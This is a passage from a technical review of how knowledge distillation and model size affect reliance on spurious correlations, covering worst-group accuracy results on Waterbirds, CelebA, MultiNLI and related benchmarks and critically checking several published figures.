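With debiased teachers, AGRE-KD reached a worst-group accuracy of 87.9% on Waterbirds and 75.9% on CivilComments, compared with 82.9% and 75.0% when the teachers were averaged equally. On CelebA, worst-group accuracy reportedly rose from 83.4% to 91.9%, but the reported average accuracy is 91.7%. At least one of those last two figures must be wrong, because the worst group can't be more accurate than the average.

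If all the teachers are biased, weighting can do much less. With ERM teachers, AGRE-KD's worst-group accuracy was 55.0% on Waterbirds and 37.6% on CelebA, far below the results with debiased teachers. *Residual-as-Teacher* (2026) notes that weighting, confidence filtering and temperature scaling may reduce the effect of a teacher's bias, but the student is still trained to imitate the teacher.

### Misleading signals in language-model distillation

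Similar remedies now exist for generative language models, but the two described here come without a test of whether the student relies on a shortcut more than its teacher. In on-policy distillation, the student writes a response and the teacher evaluates each token (a word or part of a word) as a possible continuation. Jiang, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *When Teachers Mislead*, argue that some of this feedback reflects stock phrases and formatting habits instead of the task. They compare the student's and teacher's probabilities for each token:

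A = ln(student's probability) − ln(teacher's probability)

They calculate A with and without the prompt, keeping the student's response so far in both cases. If A is large but hardly changes without the prompt, they drop the token from the loss.

Suppose the student assigns "therefore" a probability of 0.6 and the teacher assigns it 0.1, so A is 1.79. If removing the prompt changes these probabilities to 0.5 and 0.09, A becomes 1.71 and the method drops the token. If removing it changes both to 0.2, A falls to zero and the method keeps the token. A limit on the share of the loss removed prevents the method from dropping too much useful feedback.

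Jiang and colleagues distilled Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, which can process images as well as text, into a model with 2 billion weights, using on-policy distillation with a filter that drops some tokens. The filter raised the student's average score by 3.5 points on visual understanding, to 54.0, and by 3.1 points on visual reasoning, to 63.5. Dropping a similar share of tokens at random raised the score by only 0.4 points on one visual reasoning test and lowered it by 1.2 on another, so the choice of tokens seems to matter.

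However, this method removes signals that are almost the opposite of shortcuts in the sense used here. A shortcut depends on a property of the input, such as the word "never" in a hypothesis. Removing the prompt would remove that word and change the teacher's feedback, so the filter would probably keep the shortcut signal. The experiments measure accuracy on ordinary benchmarks and include no examples where a known cue is misleading.

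Xie, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Spurious Correlations Between Question and Answer via Chain-of-Thought Correctness Perception Distillation*, address students that learn from a teacher's written reasoning. Such a student may learn to go directly from the question to the answer and write reasoning that doesn't support it. Their method, CoPeD, trains the student to answer using correct reasoning and to revise incorrect reasoning. It also weights each example i by its loss on the reasoning, L_r, and on the answer, L_a:

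wᵢ ∝ exp( −(L_r + L_a + |L_r − L_a|) / τ )

The sum in parentheses is twice the larger of the two losses, so the weight is highest for examples on which the student already does well. RMC and DEDIER instead try to reduce the relative influence of easy examples. Giving easy examples more weight may help against faulty reasoning in the training data, but it could strengthen a shortcut that makes some examples easy.

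Xie and colleagues used two language models to judge whether the teacher's and students' written reasoning supported their answers. The judges found that it did in 86.8% of cases for the teacher, 74.2% for an ordinary student and 81.2% for a CoPeD student. This suggests that the ordinary student's answers depended less on its written reasoning than the teacher's did, but it doesn't show that a cue in the question determined those answers.

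The teacher's scores also raise doubts about the comparison. The judges found that the teacher's reasoning supported the correct answer in 73.2% of cases, but its accuracy on the same benchmark was 42.6%. If its reasoning supported its own answer 86.8% of the time, and never supported two different answers at once, it could have supported the correct answer in at most 55.8% of cases. Either the judges accepted reasoning that didn't determine the answer, or the accuracy and the judges' scores come from different sets of responses.

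## How far model size explains the difference

Changing the labels, targets or example weights can make a student rely less on a shortcut without changing its size. Size alone often doesn't explain the remaining difference. Larger networks rely less on shortcuts only with some data and training methods, and small networks can often rely on them much less than compressed ones do.

### Larger image classifiers

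Pham, Chan and colleagues (2021), in *The Effect of Model Size on Worst-Group Generalization*, trained networks of many sizes with ERM, including ResNets with 18 to 152 layers and BERT models of different depths and widths. Increasing model size didn't lower worst-group accuracy in any setting. With pretrained networks, it raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds and MultiNLI but made little difference on CelebA. With networks trained from scratch, size had almost no effect on any dataset.

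Training method mattered more than size. The ERM networks in their comparison reached 39.5% worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds, compared with 84.6% for group DRO in the 2019 study that introduced the dataset. On CelebA the figures were 58.4% and 88.3%. The two studies used different training setups, so the comparison is rough. Still, both gaps are larger than the improvement from replacing ResNet-18 with ResNet-152 on Waterbirds, which reduced worst-group error by about 18% (it is unclear from the paper whether this is relative or in percentage points).

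Larger networks had lower worst-group accuracy when trained with a different objective. In *An Investigation of Why Overparameterization Exacerbates Spurious Correlations*, Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020) divided each example's loss by its group's share of the training data, so that all groups counted equally. On CelebA, they trained a ResNet-10 at widths from 1 to 96. The narrowest network had a worst-group accuracy of 74.4%, while networks wide enough to fit every training example scored below 40%. On Waterbirds, they trained a classifier on random combinations of a fixed ResNet-18's features. Worst-group accuracy was 73.4% with 90 combinations, but at most 57.6% with enough combinations to fit all the training data. Average accuracy rose with model size on both datasets.

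The two studies are compatible. Sagawa and colleagues also found low worst-group accuracy at every size when they used ERM. When Pham and colleagues repeated the Waterbirds experiment without the extra weights, worst-group accuracy rose with size until it levelled off at about 50%. The weights help small classifiers much more than large ones. A small classifier can't fit every example, so training gives priority to the most heavily weighted ones, whereas a large classifier can fit them all regardless of weight.

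### Memorizing the exceptions

Sagawa and colleagues explain that large networks do poorly because they tend to learn solutions that require memorizing fewer examples. A network that uses the background has to memorize the birds on unusual backgrounds, while one that uses the bird has to memorize the images where the bird is hard to recognize. If there are fewer images of the first kind than the second, using the background requires less memorization.

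Their simulation makes it possible to estimate both numbers. It has 3,000 training examples, 10% of them bias-conflicting. The core feature consists of 100 noisy values, and a rule that averages them gets about 84% of the examples right. The spurious feature has much less noise and reveals the spurious attribute almost perfectly. The approximate number of examples to memorize is then:

using the spurious feature: 0.10 × 3,000 = 300

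using the core feature: 0.16 × 3,000 = 480

Relying on the spurious feature requires less memorization than relying on the core feature, and large models in the simulation did rely on it. Their worst-group accuracy levelled off at about 45%, compared with 71.5% for the best small model. If half the examples were bias-conflicting, a model using the spurious feature would have to memorize 1,500 examples, while one using the core feature would still have to memorize 480. In that balanced setting, larger models did better than small ones on the worst group.

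The researchers proved a version of this result for a linear classifier with extra noise inputs that it can use to memorize examples. Among the solutions that fit the training data, training selects the one with the smallest weights, and memorizing an example requires additional weight. If at most one example in 2,001 is bias-conflicting and the spurious feature has very little noise, a large enough classifier misclassifies at least two-thirds of the worst group. The theorem doesn't apply to Waterbirds, where one example in 20 is bias-conflicting, although the experiments show a similar pattern.

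Removing examples from the larger groups until all groups are the same size reverses the effect of model size. On CelebA, this left 3.4% of the training data. A large network trained on it had an average accuracy of 88.9% and a worst-group accuracy of 84.9%. The small network trained on all the data with reweighted examples scored 88.7% and 74.4%. The large network was 10.5 points better on the worst group at nearly the same average accuracy, but the two networks had different training data.

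### Larger language models

Language models provide the best evidence that larger networks rely less on shortcuts. In *An Empirical Study on Robustness to Spurious Correlations using Pre-trained Language Models*, Tu, Lalwani and colleagues (2020) compared BERT-base (110 million weights) with BERT-large (340 million). They also tested RoBERTa, which has the same architecture but was trained on about ten times as much text. The table shows accuracy in percent, averaged over five runs.

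| Model | MNLI | HANS | QQP | PAWS (QQP) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base, not pretrained | 67.9 | 49.9 | 83.0 | 40.6 |
| BERT-base | 84.5 | 62.5 | 90.8 | 36.1 |
| BERT-large | 86.2 | 71.4 | 91.3 | 40.1 |
| RoBERTa-base | 87.4 | 74.1 | 91.5 | 42.6 |
| RoBERTa-large | 89.1 | 77.1 | 89.0 | 39.5 |

BERT-large was 8.9 points more accurate than BERT-base on HANS but only 1.7 points more accurate on MNLI. RoBERTa-base, which has the same architecture as BERT-base, scored 11.6 points higher than BERT-base on HANS and also beat BERT-large. Pretraining can therefore matter more than size. This complicates comparisons between a BERT-base teacher and a small student, because they may have learned different amounts from pretraining.

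Tu and colleagues trace the advantage of pretrained models to a few training examples that contradict the shortcut. MNLI has 727 pairs in which every word of the hypothesis appears in the premise but the premise doesn't entail the hypothesis. The researchers removed non-entailment pairs from the training data, starting with those that had the most word overlap. After they had removed 6.4%, most of the pretrained models scored close to chance on HANS. Removing the same number of random examples didn't cause a similar drop.

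The number of counterexamples a model needs depends on the shortcut. QQP has 247 pairs that contradict the word-overlap rule, yet larger models were barely better than smaller ones on PAWS. Models fine-tuned directly on HANS soon reached 100% accuracy, but those fine-tuned on PAWS struggled to reach about 90% with nearly 12,000 examples. PAWS sentences are longer and more complex, so the few relevant pairs in QQP may not be enough even for a large model.

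*Chunky Post-Training* (2026) found no obvious relationship between size and reliance on spurious correlations in much larger models. It compared Tülu 3 models with 8, 70 and 405 billion weights, all fine-tuned on the same examples. Models of every size learned accidental patterns from that data, such as omitting an introductory sentence when a request contained "Write a Python function", although the smallest model learned them most consistently.

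In one task from *Assessing Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Post-Training Language Models* (2025), whether a larger Llama model outscored a smaller one depended on the training method. With KTO, the model with 3 billion weights scored 45.0% and the one with 70 billion scored 41.6%. With DPO, the smaller model scored 35.8% and the larger one 38.2%. *Escaping the SpuriVerse* (2025) tested 15 large image-processing models on 124 kinds of spurious correlation and found that even the best often relied on the misleading cue.

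### A penalty on large weights

A model can also use a spurious feature when it is able to represent the correct rule exactly. Bombari and Mondelli (2025), in *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression*, show this for linear regression with a penalty λ on the squared size of the weights. They measure reliance by replacing the core feature with an unrelated one and keeping the spurious feature, for example by putting a truck in front of the blue background from a picture of a boat:

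C = covariance between the model's output for the altered input and the original label

If the model ignores the background, C is zero.

A simple case shows why the penalty matters. Suppose the core feature equals the label, which is 1 or −1, and the spurious feature has a correlation of 0.9 with it. With unlimited data and no penalty, the model gives the core feature a weight of 1 and the spurious feature a weight of 0. With λ = 0.1, the best weights are

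core: (1.1 − 0.9²) / (1.1² − 0.9²) = 0.725

spurious: (0.9 × 0.1) / (1.1² − 0.9²) = 0.225

The output is still 0.95 when both features are 1, but it drops to 0.50 when they differ. Splitting the weight between two correlated features reduces the penalty and barely hurts performance on bias-aligned examples.

With limited, noisy data, some penalty improves average performance. Bombari and Mondelli prove that, under certain conditions, the penalty with the lowest ordinary test loss lies in a range where a larger penalty increases reliance on the spurious feature. An engineer who chooses the penalty by average performance alone would therefore accept some reliance on that feature. The proof assumes normally distributed data, many more examples than input dimensions, and core inputs that don't correlate with each other.

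Very wide networks can behave as if they had such a penalty even when the engineer sets none. For a network whose first layer is random and fixed, with p trainable weights and n training examples, the effective penalty is

λ_effective = 2dr/n + 2dλ/(m²p)

Here d is the number of input values in each feature, m measures the linear part of the activation function, and r is the ratio of its squared nonlinear part to its squared linear part. As p grows, the second term approaches zero and the first stays the same. As a very wide network gets wider, its reliance on the spurious feature therefore levels off above zero. The result applies only when p is much larger than n, so it doesn't cover networks that compression has made too small to fit their training data.

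### What a small network can learn

In Lee and Lee's CelebA experiment, the student distilled at α = 0.5 scored 28.7 points below the larger teacher on the worst group. A student of the same size trained with group DRO matched the teacher's average accuracy and came within 4.3 points of it on the worst group. Model size alone can therefore explain at most 4.3 points of the distilled student's gap, and at least 24.4 points must come from how it was trained.

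On HANS, which tests for the word-overlap shortcut, size can similarly account for at most 2 of the 8.4 points that originally separated MiniLM from BERT-base, because Du and colleagues' RMC method brought MiniLM within 2 points of BERT-base. These limits apply only to the networks tested, and a much smaller student might be unable to learn the core feature.

### Learning the easier feature first

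A network that can represent the core feature may still learn to use the shortcut because of simplicity bias, the tendency of networks to learn simple predictive features before complex ones and sometimes to ignore the complex ones entirely.

*The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (2020) describes an extreme case. The researchers constructed inputs with several features, each of which could predict the label. A single threshold on the simplest feature separated the two classes, while on the others the classes alternated in five bands. Randomizing the simplest feature reduced the networks to chance accuracy, but randomizing all the complex ones left their performance perfect. The networks had learned to use only the simplest feature, and adding more complex ones made no difference.

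A more predictive core feature can partly overcome this bias. In an experiment in *What shapes feature representations?* (2020), an easy feature predicted the label 65% of the time and a hard one predicted it 90%. The networks learned the easy feature first. As they learned the hard one, they used the easy one less but didn't stop using it. Part of the easy feature's advantage may have come from the untrained network, from which the researchers could read that feature with about 75% accuracy.

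*SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (2026) studies a two-layer network trained on a task where the correct rule depends on whether two inputs differ. Neither input is informative alone, but the spurious feature can predict the label by itself. The paper proves that the spurious feature competes with the correct rule during training and eventually suppresses it.

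Most of this evidence comes from artificial data, where researchers can define exactly which feature is simpler. Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023) make the same point about earlier studies in *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks* and propose a more general definition of simplicity for networks with one hidden layer. For natural images, Bombari and Mondelli treat a background as simple if most of its variation lies in a few directions. When they spread this variation more evenly across directions in pictures of boats and trucks, their model relied less on the background.

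A spurious feature isn't always easier to learn than the correct one. *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (2026) reports training a ResNet-18 from scratch on a version of Waterbirds with smaller birds. The network learned one shortcut label faster than the correct label in early training, but learned another more slowly. Simplicity bias can also harm some groups even when the data contain no shortcut. According to *Simplicity Bias Leads to Amplified Performance Disparities* (2022), a model can perform worse on groups whose examples are more complex, even when the data are balanced.

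Simplicity bias affects large networks too, so it alone can't explain why smaller ones rely more on shortcuts. Smaller networks might need more training to learn the harder feature. When Tu and colleagues fine-tuned BERT-base, accuracy on MNLI levelled off after about three epochs, but accuracy on HANS kept rising until about the tenth. Du and colleagues stopped training all their models after five epochs. If small models learn from the rare examples more slowly, some of the difference on HANS may come from stopping training too early.

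Training a small model for longer would help show whether it lacks the capacity to use the core feature or only needs more time to learn it. If it caught up with the larger model on HANS, it had enough capacity and needed more time. If its accuracy levelled off below the larger model's and it still couldn't fit the training pairs that contradict the shortcut, limited capacity would be more likely.

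### A feature the student cannot represent

Research on adversarial robustness has studied cases where the student can't use one of the teacher's features. A network is adversarially robust if tiny, deliberately chosen changes to an image don't alter its prediction. In adversarial distillation, a robust teacher guides a student that trains on images altered this way.

Lee and Chung (2026), in *Toward Understanding Adversarial Distillation*, looked for CIFAR-10 training images that networks of a given size consistently fail to classify under attack. For each architecture, they compared 60 networks trained in six ways. All 60 of the small MobileNet-V2 networks failed on 8,979 of the 50,000 images, compared with 5,217 for ResNet-18 and 1,559 for a much larger WideResNet. Larger networks can therefore classify many of the images that are too hard for small networks under attack.

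The accompanying theory uses a two-layer student and two kinds of training example. In most examples, the label depends on a feature the student can learn, but in a small number it depends on a different feature that the student's weights can't respond to. The rest of the input is random noise. The theory compares two teachers that are both confident on the first kind of example. On the second kind, one is also confident, and the other gives each class a probability of 0.5.

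Suppose the student also starts at a probability of 0.5 on an example it can't learn properly. If the teacher gives the same answer, the student has no error to correct. If the teacher assigns the correct class a probability near 1, the error is about 0.5, and the student can reduce it only by memorizing noise. The proof shows that this memorized noise makes the student vulnerable to attack even on new examples that have the learnable feature. Under attack, its error rate on these examples is at least about 50%, while that of the uncertain teacher's student is near zero.

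The theorem requires strong assumptions. The number of input dimensions must exceed roughly the square of the number of training examples, and the unlearnable examples must be very rare. During training, attacks can change only the part of the input that contains the informative feature. The guarantee for the uncertain teacher's student covers only a limited training time, but that time is long enough for the other student to memorize noise.

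Experiments with CIFAR-10 gave similar results. Lee and Chung compared two robust teachers, one confident on the hard images and the other uncertain, using five distillation methods. The students' average accuracy on ordinary images was 84.3% with the confident teacher and 85.1% with the uncertain one. Under a strong attack, it was 40.7% and 50.6%, respectively. The two teachers differed in other ways too, so their confidence may not explain the whole difference.

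By analogy, if a student couldn't recognize a bird, a confident teacher would lead it to use anything else that predicts the answer, including the background. But the theory contains no such cue, only noise that the student memorizes for individual examples. Making the teacher less confident on hard examples might also do harm when there is a shortcut, because bias-conflicting examples may be among the hardest, and they provide the evidence that the shortcut is wrong.

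Hara and Hino (2026), in *Knowledge Distillation under Teacher Misspecification*, propose a way to distinguish a student that is too small from a teacher that has missed part of the task. They subtract the student's error in imitating the teacher from its error on the task itself:

Δ = task error − imitation error

If the teacher lacks a feature, the student can imitate the teacher well and still do badly on the task, so Δ is large. If the student is too small, its imitation error stays high. For a debiased teacher, an engineer would have to measure both errors on bias-conflicting examples, because average errors can hide reliance on a shortcut.

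### Teachers and students of different sizes

Cheng and colleagues found that students closer in size to their teachers lost less accuracy relative to them and agreed with them more often. Some of this would happen without distillation, because networks of similar size tend to perform similarly.

Comparing the smallest image students with undistilled networks of the same size suggests that larger teachers can reduce worst-group accuracy, though not consistently. The table shows the reduction in points, averaged over ERM and the debiasing methods.

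| Teacher size | Loss compared with no teacher |
|---|---|
| Tiny | 0.5 |
| Small | 1.6 |
| Medium | 3.3 |
| Base | 7.5 |
| Large | 1.9 |

Cheng and colleagues also report that, for the smallest student trained with ERM, replacing a medium teacher with a base-size one raised the spurious gap from 6.5 to 8.1 points. They interpret this increase to mean that the student became more biased. However, the accompanying chart shows differences between teachers and students. If 6.5 and 8.1 are such differences, a less biased teacher could produce the same increase without any change in the student.

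They suggest that a small student may lack the capacity to match a much larger teacher, or that combining distillation with a debiasing method may make training harder. The second explanation can't account for the increase from 6.5 to 8.1, because ERM includes no debiasing.

The researchers tested three remedies:

- Data augmentation uses training data with weaker spurious correlations. For text, they used generated examples filtered to reduce such correlations. For images, they used data with equal groups.
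- Distillation in steps trains a slightly smaller student, which then teaches the next smaller one, until the student reaches the desired size.
- Starting from teacher weights copies the teacher's first few layers into a smaller student, or all its weights if the two are the same size.

The table shows how many points of accuracy students lost relative to their teachers. The last column is the OOD drop minus the in-distribution drop, or the change in the spurious gap.

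| Method | In-distribution loss | OOD loss | Published change in gap | Calculated change in gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain distillation | 5.1 | 7.3 | 12.7 | 2.2 |
| Data augmentation | 2.3 | 5.4 | 8.2 | 3.1 |
| Distillation in steps | 3.6 | 5.9 | 9.9 | 2.3 |
| Starting from teacher weights | 4.7 | 6.5 | 11.5 | 1.8 |

The published changes in the gap are all within half a point of the sum of the two accuracy losses, so the researchers may have added the numbers instead of subtracting them. The paper's claim that data augmentation narrows the gap by 4.5 points is therefore unreliable. When the numbers are subtracted, the gap is 0.9 points wider with data augmentation than with plain distillation, because in-distribution accuracy improved more than OOD accuracy.

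All three remedies reduced the OOD loss, data augmentation by 1.9 points, distillation in steps by 1.4 and starting from teacher weights by 0.8. Data augmentation changed the training data for teachers as well as students, so its benefit isn't specific to distillation. When students were compared with undistilled networks of the same size, the apparent OOD loss was 0.7 points. Data augmentation reduced it to 0.2 and distillation in steps to 0.5, while starting from teacher weights left it unchanged.

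## Where in the student network the robustness is lost

A network can misclassify a waterbird on land for two reasons. Its features, the values that the earlier layers pass to the last layer, may contain too little information about the bird. Or they may contain enough, but the last layer gives the background too much weight. The last layer computes

scores = W · φ(x) + b

where φ(x) stands for the features of image x, and W and b are the layer's own weights.

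Suppose one feature is 1 for a waterbird and −1 for a landbird, and another is 1 for water and −1 for land. If the last layer gives the bird feature a weight of 1 and the background feature 1.5, a waterbird on land scores 1 − 1.5 = −0.5, and the network classifies it as a landbird. Lowering the background weight to 0.5 raises the score to 0.5 and corrects the error. No choice of weights can correct the error if no feature reflects the bird.

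### Retraining only the last layer

Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, separated the two explanations with a method called deep feature reweighting (DFR). They train a network with ERM, then replace its last layer with a logistic regression and leave the other layers unchanged. They fit the regression on held-out examples with equal numbers from every group, using a penalty that sets the weights of unhelpful features to zero. They repeat the fit ten times on different balanced subsets and average the results.

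The table shows average accuracy followed by worst-group accuracy, in percent, for a ResNet-50 on images and BERT on text.

| Dataset | ERM | ERM, last layer retrained | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 98.1 / 74.9 | 94.2 / 92.9 | 93.5 / 91.4 |
| CelebA | 95.3 / 46.9 | 91.3 / 88.3 | 92.9 / 88.9 |
| MultiNLI | 82.8 / 65.9 | 82.1 / 74.7 | 81.4 / 77.7 |
| CivilComments | 92.1 / 55.6 | 87.2 / 70.1 | 88.9 / 69.9 |

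On three of the four datasets, retraining one layer did about as well on the worst group as training the whole network with group DRO, so the ERM networks' features must have contained much of the information needed to classify the rare groups. Average accuracy fell by about four to five points on those three datasets, much as it does with group DRO.

A network can learn the core feature even without seeing any bias-conflicting examples. Kirichenko and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 on a version of Waterbirds in which every bird was on its usual background. It got only 38.4% of the worst group right on ordinary test images. When they replaced the test backgrounds with plain grey, it got 94% of the harder bird type right, almost the same as a network trained on balanced backgrounds.

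That network started from weights pretrained on ImageNet, which already help to recognize birds. In another experiment, the researchers trained a small ResNet on images with a handwritten digit above a second picture. When the digit always predicted the label, the network scored 0% on the worst group. But when the second picture was another digit or a piece of clothing, a new linear classifier could still identify it from the network's features. This did not work well for cars and trucks, which are harder to tell apart, unless the digit predicted the wrong label in at least 1% of the training images.

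### What debiased training changes

Izmailov, Kirichenko and colleagues (2022), in *On Feature Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations*, used the same method to compare the features that different kinds of training produce. The table shows worst-group accuracy in percent before and after they retrained the last layer.

| Dataset | ERM, before | ERM, after | Group DRO, before | Group DRO, after |
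|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 68.9 | 91.1 | 90.7 | 89.9 |
| CelebA | 44.0 | 89.4 | 90.6 | 91.1 |
| MultiNLI | 67.5 | 72.6 | 73.5 | 73.3 |
| CivilComments | 61.0 | 78.8 | 80.4 | 77.3 |

Group DRO led by 6 to 47 points before retraining, but afterwards the two methods differed by less than two points on every dataset. Group DRO therefore seems to work mainly by improving the last layer's weights rather than the features.

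The Waterbirds result is limited evidence about the effect of training on that dataset. Izmailov and colleagues also fitted a new last layer to a ResNet-50 that had been pretrained on ImageNet but never trained on Waterbirds, and it reached 88.2% on the worst group. BERT-base, by contrast, reached only 37.4% on MultiNLI before training on that dataset and 73.8% afterwards, so it learned most of the useful features from MultiNLI.

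Izmailov and colleagues found that, across dozens of image classifiers, worst-group accuracy after retraining the last layer rose roughly in line with ordinary average accuracy on Waterbirds and CelebA. If compressed networks follow the same trend, a student with the same average accuracy as its teacher should have features of similar quality, and its lower worst-group accuracy would come from the last layer. But Izmailov and colleagues did not test any distilled or pruned networks.

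A network of the student's size can represent the core feature well. When Kenfack and colleagues retrained the last layer of a ResNet-18 trained by ERM, without a teacher, its worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds and CelebA was higher than that of their students distilled from debiased teachers. However, a student trained by distillation might have different features from one trained by ERM.

Retraining the last layer of the distilled student itself would be a more direct test. Suppose the teacher scores 90% on the worst group and the student 70%. If retraining raised the student to 89%, the information was already in its features. If it raised the student only to 72%, the features were probably the problem.

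### Where retraining falls short

The last layer can only reweight features, so it can't separate a core and a spurious attribute that affect the same neuron. *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?* (Le, Schlötterer and Seifert, 2023) found signs of such neurons in a ResNet-50 trained on ISIC, a collection of skin-lesion photographs. Some neurons responded to the lesion in images without a colored patch, but to the patch in images that had one. The retrained last layer kept some of these neurons, even though it gave 96% of all neurons a weight of zero. This evidence comes from heat maps of selected images, and the researchers caution that such maps may be inaccurate.

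Their group accuracies, in percent, also suggest that the retrained network still used the patches.

| Group | ERM | Last layer retrained |
|---|---|---|
| Malignant, no patch | 64.4 | 85.8 |
| Malignant, patch | 65.0 | 98.6 |
| Benign, no patch | 94.3 | 77.7 |
| Benign, patch | 100.0 | 95.8 |

Le and colleagues report an increase in worst-group accuracy from 64.4% to 85.8%, but they measure both figures on the group that was worst under ERM. After retraining, the lowest accuracy is 77.7%, for benign lesions without a patch, so worst-group accuracy by the usual definition rose by 13 points instead of 21.

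After retraining, accuracy on both benign and malignant lesions was much higher with a patch than without one. The original shortcut, that a patch means a benign lesion, would have lowered accuracy on malignant lesions with patches. The researchers had to create those images by pasting patches in, so the new last layer may have learned to tell pasted patches from real ones, though the study didn't test this.

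Kirichenko and colleagues found that retraining the last layer also reduces reliance on texture only partly. A ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet chose shape over texture in 21.4% of cases where the two conflicted. Retraining its last layer on images without their original textures raised this to 34.0%, while training the whole network on them raised it to 81.4%.

### Copying the teacher's last layer

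If the last layer is where most of a teacher's resistance to the shortcut lies, a student might acquire that resistance by using the same layer. Lee and Lee based their method, DeTT, on this idea. As in their ImageNet experiment, they give the student a frozen copy of the debiased teacher's last layer and train the other layers to match the teacher's features. If the student has fewer features than the teacher, they add a projector, a few trainable layers that convert the student's features to the teacher's dimensions. ResNet-18 needs one to match ResNet-50, but DistilBERT and BERT already have the same dimensions. Before training the student, they flag the examples that a briefly trained ERM network gets wrong, as JTT does, and they give these more weight in the loss:

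L = average of wᵢ · ‖ Π(φ_S(xᵢ)) − φ_T(xᵢ) ‖²

Here φ_S and φ_T are the student's and teacher's features, and Π is the projector. The weight wᵢ is 1 for ordinary examples and 50 for flagged ones in the main experiments.

If the student's features match the teacher's exactly, the student gives the same answers. If they don't, the squared error counts errors in every feature equally, whether or not the last layer uses that feature. Suppose the teacher's last layer gives the bird feature a weight of 1 and the background feature a weight of 0. A student that is off by 0.5 on the bird feature has the same loss as one that is off by 0.5 on the background feature, but only the first student's score changes. SubDistill reduces this problem by matching only the directions that affect the teacher's decision.

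### Testing the two parts of DeTT

Lee and Lee tested the image students with and without each part. The table shows accuracy in percent and, for the worst group, the published spread over three runs.

| Last layer copied | Examples upweighted | Waterbirds, average | Waterbirds, worst group | CelebA, average | CelebA, worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | 88.6 | 84.9 ± 0.5 | 93.7 | 84.4 ± 1.2 |
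| Yes | No | 82.1 | 71.4 ± 2.2 | 93.0 | 89.0 ± 0.4 |
| No | Yes | 88.4 | 86.3 ± 1.2 | 93.4 | 89.1 ± 2.2 |
| Yes | Yes | 90.1 | 87.5 ± 1.3 | 92.8 | 89.5 ± 0.7 |

These results only weakly support Lee and Lee's conclusion that both parts are essential for good worst-group accuracy. With upweighting already applied, copying the last layer added 1.2 points on Waterbirds and 0.4 on CelebA. If the published spreads are standard deviations, the standard errors of these differences are about 1.0 and 1.3 points, so chance could explain both. On CelebA, either part alone did almost as well as the two together.

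The clearest effect was on Waterbirds, where copying the teacher's last layer without upweighting lowered worst-group accuracy by 13.5 points. Because the student and teacher had identical last layers, the whole 19.4-point gap between them must have arisen earlier, in the student's features or the projector. Those features may still have contained information about the bird, since a last layer fitted to them might have recovered some of the loss.

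The comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of copying the teacher's last layer, because the two groups of students were trained differently. Those with a copied layer learned to match the teacher's features by squared error, while the others learned to match its output probabilities. A fairer test would train two students to match features in the same way, then give one the teacher's last layer and fit a new last layer for the other.

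### What upweighting changes

The published weighted group sizes for Waterbirds show that upweighting emphasizes bias-aligned images as well as bias-conflicting ones. They imply that the ERM network misclassified 118 landbirds on water, 224 waterbirds on water and 16 landbirds on land. The figure for waterbirds on land must be a misprint, since it implies 92 errors among 56 images. Even if the network misclassified all 56, more than half the upweighted images were bias-aligned.

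Upweighting increased bias-conflicting examples' share of the total training weight from 5% to at most 35%. It also increased waterbirds' share from 23% to more than half, so part of its benefit may come from correcting the imbalance between the two bird types.

The best weight depends on the dataset. On Waterbirds, worst-group accuracy rose from 76.6% with a weight of 5 to 84.7% with 20 and 87.5% with 50. On CelebA, weights of 5 and 20 gave 88.0% and 88.3%, slightly below the 89.0% without upweighting. Lee and Lee therefore need validation examples labeled for the spurious attribute to choose the weight. An engineer with such labels could also use them to retrain the student's last layer.

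### Comparing layers

Cheng and colleagues looked for differences throughout the network, using centered kernel alignment (CKA) to compare each student layer with each teacher layer. CKA measures whether two layers treat the same inputs as similar, even if the layers differ in size. If X and Y contain the two layers' activations for the same inputs, with each column's average subtracted, then

CKA = ‖XᵀY‖² / ( ‖XᵀX‖ · ‖YᵀY‖ )

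where ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. The result is 1 if the layers match up to rotation and overall scale, and 0 if their activations are uncorrelated.

On in-distribution inputs, the early, middle and late student layers each resembled the corresponding teacher layers. On out-of-distribution (OOD) inputs, the middle and late layers matched less well. Cheng and colleagues say this explains the students' lower OOD accuracy.

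Two layers can have high CKA on in-distribution inputs without representing the same feature. Suppose a teacher layer represents only the bird type and a student layer only the background, with one value each. CKA is then the squared correlation between bird type and background. With equal numbers of both bird types and 95% of each type on its usual background, the correlation is 0.9 and CKA is 0.81. If half of each type is on each background, CKA is 0.

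Low similarity between the student and teacher on out-of-distribution inputs doesn't show that the student uses a shortcut. The student may represent the core feature less accurately, or differ from the teacher in ways that don't affect its answers. Comparing the teacher with a small network trained without the teacher would help show whether distillation contributed to the difference.

### Comparing attention heads and MLP layers

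Cheng and colleagues also looked for circuits, the sets of connected components that produce a particular behavior. The components were attention heads and MLP layers, which process each word's representation separately. One way to measure a component's effect is to replace its output with the output it gives for an altered input and see how much the network's final score changes. Edge attribution patching, the method they used, estimates these changes without running a separate test for each connection:

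estimated effect ≈ (altered activation − original activation) · gradient of the score

In the teachers, the attention heads had moderately positive effects on the score, while some MLP layers had negative effects. In the distilled students, the attention heads had negative effects and the MLP layers showed no consistent pattern. The paper attributes the change in the attention heads to distillation. But the heads also had negative effects in networks of the students' size trained without a teacher, so small size may be enough to explain the change.

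The distilled and undistilled networks did differ in how they used their MLP layers. In the undistilled networks, only the final MLP layer had a strong positive effect, while the distilled ones relied more on MLP layers generally. Yet their OOD accuracies on the text datasets were nearly the same, so a different circuit doesn't necessarily make a network more or less robust.

Patching can show that a component affects the score within one network, but not that a difference between two networks' components causes the difference in their OOD accuracy. To test that, researchers would have to make the student's components behave more like the teacher's, leave the rest of the student unchanged, and check whether OOD accuracy improves.

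Starting the student from the teacher's weights is the closest the study comes to such a test. Stanton and colleagues had found that this makes the two networks' activations more similar, but here it reduced the OOD loss only slightly. Cheng and colleagues don't report whether it made their students' activations more similar to the teacher's, and this initialization also changes the whole starting point of training. The small gain therefore doesn't show whether the differences they found help cause the OOD loss.
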